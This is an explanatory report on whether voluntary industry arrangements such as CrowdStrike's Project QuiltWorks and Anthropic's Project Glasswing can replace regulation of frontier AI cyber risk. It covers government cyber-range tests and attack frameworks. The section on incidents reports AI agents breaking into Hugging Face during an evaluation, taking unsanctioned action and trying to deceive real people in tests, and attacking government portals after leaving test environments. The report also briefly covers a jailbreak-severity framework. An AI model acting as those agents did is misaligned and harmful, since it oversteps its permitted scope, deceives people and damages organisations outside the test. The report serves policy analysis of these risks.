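# Whether Voluntary Industry Frameworks Can Replace Regulation of Frontier AI Cyber Risk

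## What frontier AI changes about cyber risk, and what replacing regulation would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which write software, operate computers and, in tests, break into networks. Cyber risk is the risk of loss when computer systems are attacked or fail. As AI models became better at attack during 2026, security vendors, AI developers, insurers and brokers began to coordinate privately against the danger, most explicitly in Project QuiltWorks, an arrangement led by the security company CrowdStrike. Whether such arrangements could replace regulation depends on the stages of an attack at which harm can still be prevented, and on who can prevent it.

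### How a flaw becomes a loss

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in how an organisation has set it up. The software's maker, a researcher or an attacker discovers it. An attacker then needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, to gain a foothold on a machine. During the intrusion that follows, the attacker collects passwords and moves towards the systems that matter. The victim suffers damage when the attacker steals data or encrypts it for ransom, or when the victim has to shut services down. A victim with insurance files a claim, and the insurer pays or refuses. Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026) puts the average ransomware claim at about $713,000 worldwide. It also relays an estimate from the security vendor SentinelOne that insurers deny more than 40% of cyber claims, mainly because the customer lacked a control or failed to give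 proper notice. A vendor's figure deserves some suspicion, but a loss clearly does not always lead to a paid claim.

To counter this sequence, the software's maker writes a patch, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. A published patch also gives attackers clues about where the flaw was, and AI may shorten the time between the patch's release and the first attacks, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026).

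So far, AI has mostly made attackers' existing methods faster and cheaper. Attackers now use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and run stages of an intrusion. On 30 November 2026, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at US agencies and critical infrastructure organisations, but it gave no number. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA saw greater speed and scale but no change in techniques or in the vulnerabilities attacked. Two weeks earlier, the FBI had warned about one such framework, ARTEX. Some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

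Scale may matter more than speed. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that skilled human attackers used to be scarce, so they went after valuable targets while everyone else faced routine automated scanning. Agents make it practical to search the forgotten subdomains and old interfaces of an organisation that no skilled attacker would have bothered with.

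The same abilities help defenders, most of all in finding vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security firm XBOW had ten experts test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than the older Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer with access to source code. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cyber work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

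Finding more flaws helps only those who can fix them, though. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the most under-appreciated threat was that AI would show how vulnerable organisations are while they lacked "the capacity to be able to triage and respond". He still expects a better position in the end, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, after a painful correction for firms that cannot use AI to defend themselves. Repairs also depend on people, who need time to make decisions even with better models. In Roth's example, an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour.

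### What the 2026 tests measured

The best public evidence on capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests whether frontier models can take over simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 attack steps, four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Both ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with some access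 to the network.

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. Its staff label each of a set of narrow tasks with the time an expert would need, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing just under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

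The margin of error on the doubling time is hard to know. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure the upper limit of its ability. Fewer than half of the tasks may have a timed human baseline (AISI says "over a third"), and the rest rely on experts' estimates. But AISI also capped the computing budget at a level that understates what the models can do, and dropping any single model from the earlier data moves the 4.7-month figure only between 4.1 and 5.0. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI on a broader range of software tasks, imply 4.2 months. None of these checks suggests a doubling time of years rather than months.

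AISI then spent five months building a harder test, "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted route in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

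The result has large caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. Some standard Windows defences were off for technical reasons. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, though no login credentials, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore mainly evidence of what a model can do once inside a network, and much weaker evidence of whether it can break in. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

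Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own. Part of his reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

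OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own model, Astra, using its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote for itself that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model reaches the top tier for cyber, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit severe unknown flaws in hardened real-world systems without a human directing each step, or plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target from a single high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this tier, and halted parts of Astra's development (Sellers, 2026, *Insurers thought the threat to cyber was bad from AI*). In its September launch announcement, which Alex Goryachev quotes, OpenAI said that Astra "meets the Critical threshold".

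OpenAI defined the tier, ran the assessment and decided what followed from it. The testing company Irregular, working with OpenAI, provided a partial outside check. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, a sharp rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, though more than half remained unsolved.

A developer's safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI found that recent open-weight models trail the most capable closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027.

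### When the agents themselves reached real systems

Several incidents in 2026 had no outside attacker. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Sellers reports that OpenAI said Astra, then in development, had no part in the breach. On 4 August, AISI disclosed an incident in its own testing in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action and tried to deceive real people in organisations, according to a summary by the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026). UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that agents also attacked the Australian health ministry and US government portals after leaving test environments, but it gives no detail.

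Responding for the NCSC, Whitehouse said that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough" and called for safeguards and real-time oversight from the start. Most advice on cyber risk is for potential victims, who should patch faster and expose less. In these cases, however, the firm or institute that ran the model created the danger, and the affected organisations had no part in the test.

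### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, before any of these incidents became public, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement to business leaders titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement carries the names of six senior officials, including the heads of the UK, Canadian and Australian centres.

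The agencies ask leaders for five things:

- reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach
- patch faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- tighten control over who has access
- rehearse for incidents before they happen

The agencies concede that none of this is new and urge defenders to use AI themselves. The statement contains no data or probabilities, so its credibility depends on the agencies' access to unpublished intelligence. AISI's later results are consistent with the statement. All five actions are for organisations that run software. The agencies also want software makers to adopt security by design, but they impose no duty on anyone.

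### Who could carry the responsibility

Five kinds of actor could do something about an attack before or after it happens. The AI developer decides who may use a model, with what safeguards, and how to contain it during tests. The software maker determines how many flaws reach customers and how soon a patch exists. The organisation that runs the software chooses what to expose to the internet and when to install the patch. The insurer carries part of the financial risk and can demand precautions during underwriting, when it decides whether to insure a customer, at what price and on what conditions. A broker arranges the policy between customer and insurer, and a reinsurer insures the insurer. The state can impose duties on all of these, has its own systems to protect, and may end up paying when nobody else can.

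ARTEX shows how easily a rule aimed at one party can miss the others. An anonymous developer released the tool on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026 and took it down in October because of the abuse, but copies kept spreading. It contains no AI model of its own and connects to other companies' models. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, so strict duties on OpenAI and Anthropic would not have affected most of this activity. One campaign compromised customers of a single product, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and opened a way into more than 2,250 organisations downstream. A downstream organisation could have patched every machine it owned and still been exposed through its supplier.

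That campaign is also a small example of systemic cyber risk, the risk that one flaw, failure or attack harms many organisations at once. Insurers face this risk as accumulation, the build-up of policies that one event could trigger together.

### One duty in three legal forms

Suppose the aim is for organisations to repair any critical flaw in an internet-facing system within three days. In a voluntary framework, a group of firms could promise this to one another, but firms may join or leave, and no public authority enforces the promise. In a technical standard, a standards body would publish the three-day deadline in a specification, with a definition of "critical" and a method for checking. Assessors can test against the standard, but it obliges nobody until a contract, an insurer or a law refers to it. Under binding regulation, a law sets the deadline, a public authority checks compliance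 and a penalty follows a breach.

Real rules do not always fit the last definition neatly. In June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal civilian agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities within set times. Urgency depends on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that federal contractors fall outside the directive, though CISA told agencies to review their contracts. Inside Privacy quotes CISA as saying it "strongly encourages" similar action by everyone else, so the directive is only advice for an organisation such as a private hospital. An earlier directive of this kind required agencies to report on known exploited flaws but, according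 to SecurityWeek, did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, so it lacked the penalty that usually backs a compulsory rule.

### What a substitute would have to do

It is fairer and more useful to compare private arrangements with laws that exist or could plausibly pass than with an ideal law. CISA's directive covers a narrow group of bodies, and a private scheme that got thousands of companies to patch faster would do good where the directive doesn't apply. Even so, anything that claims to replace regulation has to perform five tasks.

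To replace regulation, a voluntary framework has to reach the firms that create the risk. Careful firms are the most likely to join and need it least, while a developer of open-weight models or a neglected supplier may never join.

It also has to set an adequate level of care and keep it adequate. Haigh now advises organisations to address vulnerabilities within hours, not days, which would already make the three-day deadline above too slow. He also tells them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A private body has the advantage that it may be able to revise its terms faster than a legislature can, but its members may prefer a level of care that costs them less. Insurance prices might push customers towards more care, but they were falling in mid-2026, and SentinelOne expected average cyber premiums to fall by a further 11% over the year.

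Somebody also has to detect breaches of the rules. Under Directive 26-04, agencies must keep their systems open to CISA's scans and attest every quarter to the addresses they expose to the internet. A private scheme needs equivalent checks, and its members must not be able to withdraw access when the findings embarrass them.

Detection achieves little without consequences. Accountability here means a duty to answer to others for one's conduct, with consequences if the answer is inadequate. A private scheme can expel a member, and an insurer can raise premiums or refuse a claim. Courts can award damages, but the threat of damages is weaker when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay them. A small software company whose product lets attackers into thousands of networks could easily be judgment-proof.

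Finally, a substitute has to deal with externalities, harm that falls on people outside the decision or contract that caused it. In November 2026 an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions took down some of its online services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding. Pensions and benefits were still paid, but claimants could not update their details online. In one of the ARTEX campaigns, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Those people had no say in how the institutions secured their systems, and a private agreement among vendors, insurers and their customers would not normally give them one.

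## Project QuiltWorks and other industry arrangements

Project QuiltWorks is a coalition led by CrowdStrike, which is best known for Falcon, a platform that monitors customers' computers for attacks. The coalition uses frontier AI models to search customers' systems for flaws and helps to repair them. Since May 2026, it has included insurers that can cover some of the remaining risk. Almost all the public information about QuiltWorks comes from CrowdStrike's own press releases and web pages, which are a good guide to who has joined and what customers can buy but weak evidence about whether the project makes anyone safer.

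### How the coalition grew

CrowdStrike was working with insurers well before QuiltWorks. In June 2024, CrowdStrike (2024) introduced Falcon for Insurability, a programme through which insurers such as Beazley, Coalition and Resilience could offer Falcon to policyholders at preferred rates. The discount applied to the software, not the insurance premium. A year later, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that Resilience would use Falcon data to assess customers' risk, and that "qualifying" joint customers could get better insurance terms.

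CrowdStrike launched QuiltWorks on 23 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The other members at launch were the consultancies Accenture and EY, IBM's cybersecurity services business, the risk adviser Kroll, and OpenAI (CrowdStrike, 2026). Anthropic's models also power the scanning, although the launch release does not list Anthropic as a member. Eight more firms joined on 5 May, most of them large consultancies and IT contractors such as KPMG, Infosys and Wipro.

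On 28 May, CrowdStrike (2026) added three insurers (Coalition, Liberty Mutual and Resilience) and two brokers (Lockton and Marsh). Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs many customers' systems in its cloud, joined soon afterwards.

The early partners mostly serve large companies. In August, CrowdStrike extended the coalition to small and medium-sized firms through distributors such as Pax8 and TD Synnex. According to *CrowdStrike Expands QuiltWorks Frontier AI Initiative To SMB-Focused Partners* (Alspach, 2026), these distributors buy credit for CrowdStrike's products in bulk and share it among thousands of managed service providers, the contractors that run IT for small businesses. In November, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 15 more partners in Europe, including BT, Deutsche Telekom Security and the insurer Stoïk. Small firms are often the least able to defend themselves, so the expansion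 is useful if they take up the offer, but a new sales route is not evidence that they have.

### One customer's path through QuiltWorks

A hypothetical regional hospital group wrote its own patient portal, buys its booking software from a supplier and has a cyber insurance policy. It would begin QuiltWorks with an assessment, in which experts review its existing security programme and judge how much repair work it can handle. Alspach reports that partners enrolled in CrowdStrike's Engagement Licensing Program can perform these assessments, as can distributors that hold the credentials.

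Frontier models then scan the group's applications and code. CrowdStrike's data sheet for the service, *Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service*, limits the scan to "a defined scope", so somebody has to decide which systems to include, and a forgotten server outside that scope would not be examined. CrowdStrike uses the models through its own software, and neither the hospital group nor the partner gets direct access to them.

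The scan may well produce more findings than the group can fix. CrowdStrike's red team, specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission, therefore checks which findings are real. It ranks those by how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, what attackers are currently doing, and how much the affected system matters to the business. CrowdStrike presents this as an improvement on CVSS, the usual severity score for vulnerabilities, which it believes does not adequately reflect what an attacker could exploit in a particular network. Under CrowdStrike's ranking, a moderate flaw in the patient portal could come above a severe one on an isolated test machine.

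CrowdStrike recommends mitigations and offers tools to install updates and automate some of the response. It leaves code changes to its services partners or the customer's own developers. The hospital group could therefore fix the portal it wrote. The booking software is harder to fix because normally only its supplier can write the patch. The group could restrict access to the software while it waits, but CrowdStrike does not explain how the coalition would get the supplier to act.

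The group's board then receives a report on how exposed the organisation is and what it has repaired. Boards often have to approve the money and downtime for repairs, so a clear report could speed up decisions that otherwise take weeks.

Underwriting is the vaguest step. The May release promises insurers "continuous visibility" of customers' exposure, which should give them the confidence to offer cover. It does not specify whether the insurer would see every flaw, a summary score or only confirmation that the work was done. A list of unrepaired flaws might help the hospital group get cover but later give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim. A policy could prevent the insurer from using the list that way, but CrowdStrike's releases mention no such protection.

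### Who sees the data and who earns the money

Most of the data goes to CrowdStrike. Falcon already collects information from customers' machines, and in late August CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would combine this with real-time data from 12 other security vendors, including Rubrik and Zscaler. Partners who make repairs need to see the relevant findings.

Insurers are supposed to send information back through what the May release calls a "continuous feedback loop", which combines discovered vulnerabilities, knowledge about attackers, repair work and claims data. This could be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because a security vendor knows which flaws attackers could use, an insurer knows which ones led to expensive losses, and each could learn a lot from the other. But CrowdStrike has not disclosed which insurers contribute claims data, in what form, or whether any outside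 researcher may see it.

The 2025 agreement with Resilience is more concrete. Resilience's platform takes in Falcon data, checks whether the customer has set up the product properly, and estimates the financial risk. Resilience reports that, among its customers, Falcon users have the lowest rate of claims with losses. The software may be the reason, or the firms that buy Falcon may have been more careful to begin with.

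It is also unclear what the AI developers receive. A model has to process code to find flaws in it, and CrowdStrike does not explain in its public material whose servers the model runs on or how long anyone keeps the code. A hospital group would want to know this before agreeing to a scan.

CrowdStrike's project page, *Project QuiltWorks*, describes the coalition as "neither a product nor a single service". That is a fair description, but the coalition centres on a product that CrowdStrike sells, the Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service. The service is a 12-month renewable subscription, which customers can buy with credit from CrowdStrike's Falcon Flex licensing scheme. The launch release gives no price. Flex is important to CrowdStrike's growth. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that net new annual recurring revenue rose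 58% to $419.2 million in the latest quarter as customers moved more of their security to Falcon through Flex. It does not give a separate figure for QuiltWorks.

The other members have commercial reasons to join. Consultancies and IT contractors earn money from repairs. Insurers could get better information about the customers they cover, and brokers have another service to offer clients. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably earn fees when CrowdStrike uses their models. These motives are legitimate, and a profitable service may reach more organisations than a charitable one. But CrowdStrike collects its subscription whether or not the repairs prevent an attack. Insurers have a more direct interest in the outcome because they may have to pay if the repairs fail.

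The coalition also makes its customers more dependent on CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, one of the 12 vendors that supply data to QuiltWorks, for about $43.9 billion in shares. If the deal goes through, the coalition's leader will own a partner that is now independent.

### What CrowdStrike has shown so far

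CrowdStrike's releases show that a service exists, that several dozen firms have agreed to be listed as partners, and roughly what most of them do. They show less about the insurers. Coalition, Lockton and Resilience gave supportive quotes for the May release, while Liberty Mutual and Marsh are only named. None of the five announced a change to its underwriting in it.

Published results are scarce. On 5 May, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that an unnamed Fortune 100 customer of EY had identified nearly 45 million vulnerabilities within hours of using QuiltWorks. According to CrowdStrike's project page, just over 48,000 vulnerabilities were added to the public CVE catalogue in 2025, so the 45 million probably counts the same flaws many times on different machines. CrowdStrike did not disclose how many were dangerous or how many the customer repaired, though it conceded that "not everything can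 be patched". The other result in the release is that Accenture had built 27 AI agents to automate parts of the work, which is evidence of capacity but little evidence of security.

Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, called QuiltWorks "the only framework" that combines the technology to find flaws, the services to repair them and financial protection. By August he was describing it as "attempted by others, replicated by none". The first claim looks doubtful even from the release that contains it, in which Coalition's head of security says his company combines insurance with continuous monitoring, response and expert guidance. QuiltWorks adds scanning by frontier models and a much larger repair workforce, so the package may well be new, though its parts are familiar.

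Bernard also said that this is how CrowdStrike "defines the standard". If he meant a technical standard, CrowdStrike does not appear to have published one. Its releases and project page contain no minimum level of security for customers, no deadline for repairs and no rules for admitting or expelling members. Partners must meet some requirements, such as the licensing programme for assessments. The accreditation introduced in November, "QuiltWorks Sales Pioneer", goes to partners who complete four sales qualifications.

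There is no public evidence that these arrangements have affected premiums. The 2025 agreement offered some customers better terms, but its parties did not disclose who qualified or how much they would save. No insurer appears to have announced a discount for joining QuiltWorks. Private contracts may contain criteria and prices, but customers, researchers and regulators cannot use them to judge the scheme because nobody outside it can see them.

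QuiltWorks also works almost entirely with organisations that defend themselves. OpenAI is a member, but CrowdStrike's material lists no requirement for AI developers to test a model, delay its release or contain it during an evaluation. A scheme like QuiltWorks might have helped Hugging Face fix its weaknesses before OpenAI's agents broke in in July, but it had no rule that would have kept the agents inside their test.

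### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, before QuiltWorks, and mainly aims to get widely used software repaired at the source. Anthropic had trained a model, Mythos Preview, that it was unwilling to release generally without better safeguards. It expected others to build similar models soon, so it gave selected defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

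Glasswing can protect people and organizations that take no part in it, which QuiltWorks mostly cannot. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every customer that installs the update benefits, including those that have never heard of Glasswing. When the hospital group repairs its own portal, the benefit goes to the group and its patients.

Anthropic had promised to report results within 90 days and reported its first after 45. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. In a separate effort, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic explained the gap by saying that many reports were recent, some patches appear without a public notice, and maintainers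 were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that by June Glasswing was expanding to roughly 200 organisations, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. In October, Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July and that its own open-source scanning had found another 5,500, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that developers had released over 9,300 patches, equivalent to about 7% of the vulnerabilities found.

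The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, roughly the result of scaling up from 33 respondents to 200 members. Scaling up this way assumes that the members who did not respond found about as much as those who did, but they may have found less.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has tried to check Anthropic's claims against the company's public ledger of vulnerabilities. In November he found 5,276 valid, unique entries, of which 217, or about 4%, had a public fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) also reports the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL. He received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity.

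These numbers do not show that Glasswing has failed, because the ledger leaves out much of what partners find in their own products and misses fixes that developers make without announcing them. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The ledger does suggest that finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them, especially in open-source projects that depend on volunteers. QuiltWorks faces the same problem, and its paid repair workforce is a sensible response for customers who can afford it.

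In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details behind its May report and "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since attackers could use them. Still, Garrity's analysis was possible only because Anthropic publishes a ledger, and CrowdStrike offers nothing comparable for QuiltWorks.

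### Deciding who may use the strongest models

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which decides who may use its models with fewer safeguards. The lowest of its three tiers covers defensive work such as analysing malware and requires proof of identity. The second allows authorised attacks on systems and accepts only organisations, which must also meet stricter login rules. The third is for a small group that tests safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, and existing Glasswing members move into it. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet this tier's members.

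A public authority now has a role in a private scheme, though Anthropic wrote the rules. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for such work, but six months later the programme still belonged to Anthropic.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak Access, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber. It gives approved defenders access to frontier models for finding vulnerabilities, and CrowdStrike was one of its original members. In the QuiltWorks launch release, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described its purpose as "putting stronger capabilities in trusted hands". OpenAI took the same approach in August when it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

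Unlike QuiltWorks, these programmes restrain an AI developer, which withholds its strongest cyber capabilities from most users. But each developer sets its own restrictions, decides whom to trust and can change the terms. The programmes also do not restrain another developer that releases an equally capable open-weight model.

### A common score for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model ignore its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a first version of a framework for judging how serious a successful cyber jailbreak is. Business Standard lists four factors:

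- what new or restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks
- how broad or powerful that capability is
- how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice
- how easily others can discover and reproduce it

The forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. The framework rates jailbreaks much as a severity score rates software flaws. If every developer used the same ratings, they could compare problems and decide what to fix first. A contract or law could later refer to the score, for example by requiring developers to fix any jailbreak above a certain level within two days. According to Business Standard, the framework itself sets no such deadline. It is also of little use for open-weight models.

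### An open letter and a government group

In September 2026, AI developers, security companies, banks and other organisations signed an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". According to National Law Review, the letter asks organisations to accept that existing practices may no longer be enough, widen access to defensive AI, and respond collectively with governments. It also calls for attention to high-risk vulnerabilities, strong authentication and tight limits on access, much as the Five Eyes agencies did in June.

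A letter cannot compel anyone, but it may still have some legal effect. National Law Review suggests that what legally counts as "reasonable safeguards" may have changed. A company that ignored warnings from much of its industry could find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

The US government's coordination group comes closer to a public institution. In a June executive order, President Trump told the Treasury, the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office to set it up, and the White House announced it in July. AI developers and providers of essential services use the group to share information about vulnerabilities and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The article mentions no duty to join and no penalty for staying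 out, so the group is voluntary, though the government convenes it.

The group's membership could fill a gap in the company schemes. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said that it includes developers of open-source models, but he did not name them. A group run by US security agencies seems unlikely to include the Chinese developers whose models ARTEX attackers mostly used.

### Which actors each arrangement reaches

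The table compares the arrangements by the five kinds of actor that can prevent or absorb harm. A dash means the published descriptions give that actor no particular role.

| Arrangement | AI developer | Software maker | Organisation running the software | Insurer or broker | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project QuiltWorks | Supplies models, with no stated duty | Helped mainly where customers write their own code | Main customer | Members since May 2026 | — |
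| Project Glasswing | Anthropic restricts and subsidises access | Main participant | Some members, such as JPMorganChase | — | Helps to vet the top access tier |
| Trusted Access for Cyber / Daybreak Access | OpenAI restricts access | Approved users, such as CrowdStrike | Served through approved defenders | — | — |
| Frontier Model Forum framework | Main user | — | — | — | — |
| September open letter | Signatory | Signatory | Signatory and main audience | — | Asked to join a collective response |
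| US coordination group | Member | — | Essential service providers | — | Convenes the group |

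## The view that industry coordination can do the work of regulation

Supporters of this view think private firms can control some risks better than a public authority because the firms know more and have money at stake. Most of the theory is older than frontier AI and concerns "regulation by insurance", the idea that insurers reduce harm by setting, pricing and checking safety conditions. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argued that insurers already "replace or augment" some of the government's work on safety. QuiltWorks adds a security vendor with data that insurers rarely had before, which makes the argument more plausible for cyber risk than it was in 2012.

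### Why private firms might do it better

Private firms see attacks and losses first, vendors through their monitoring and insurers through claims. Courts hear only what the parties bring to them, and agencies can often inspect only a small sample of the firms they oversee. However, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, notes that government agencies often have classified intelligence about new threats.

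Private firms can also change their terms quickly. An insurer can add an exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal, without waiting for a legislature. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for most US commercial insurers, published forms that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest.

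But excluding AI claims removes cover without making anyone safer, and regulators played a part in the exclusions. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a report by The Information cited by the US think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal". Yearly policy renewal is also slow compared with the growth of AI's cyber abilities.

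Another argument is financial. In *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the condensed version of their article published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that an agency doesn't bear the cost of a badly set standard, whereas an insurer that sets the wrong premiums loses profit and may eventually go out of business. This is a good argument about insurers, up to the limits of their policies, but a weaker one about vendors, who are paid either way.

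Finally, contracts can apply the same terms across borders. AI Central observes that if insurers adopt the same wording, the same exclusion applies to a Swiss company with an American insurer and to a German manufacturer insured at Lloyd's. No national law covers both so easily. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and Pain and Romanosky cite estimates that only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance. An insurer also has no leverage over an anonymous developer like the one who released ARTEX.

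### Who claims full substitution

Few people claim that private arrangements could replace regulation altogether. Trout, Dattani and Kvist come closest in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives", using insurance that rewarded safer buildings, and they think insurance can do the same for AI. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that Dattani and Kvist co-founded. AI Central makes a narrower claim, that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government, which could be true even if they regulated it badly.

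Ben-Shahar and Logue are more careful than their article's title suggests. They accept that insurers' incentives sometimes conflict with society's and that the profit motive is "not a panacea". Even where they think insurers do most of the regulating, they leave the law to decide who is liable for harm.

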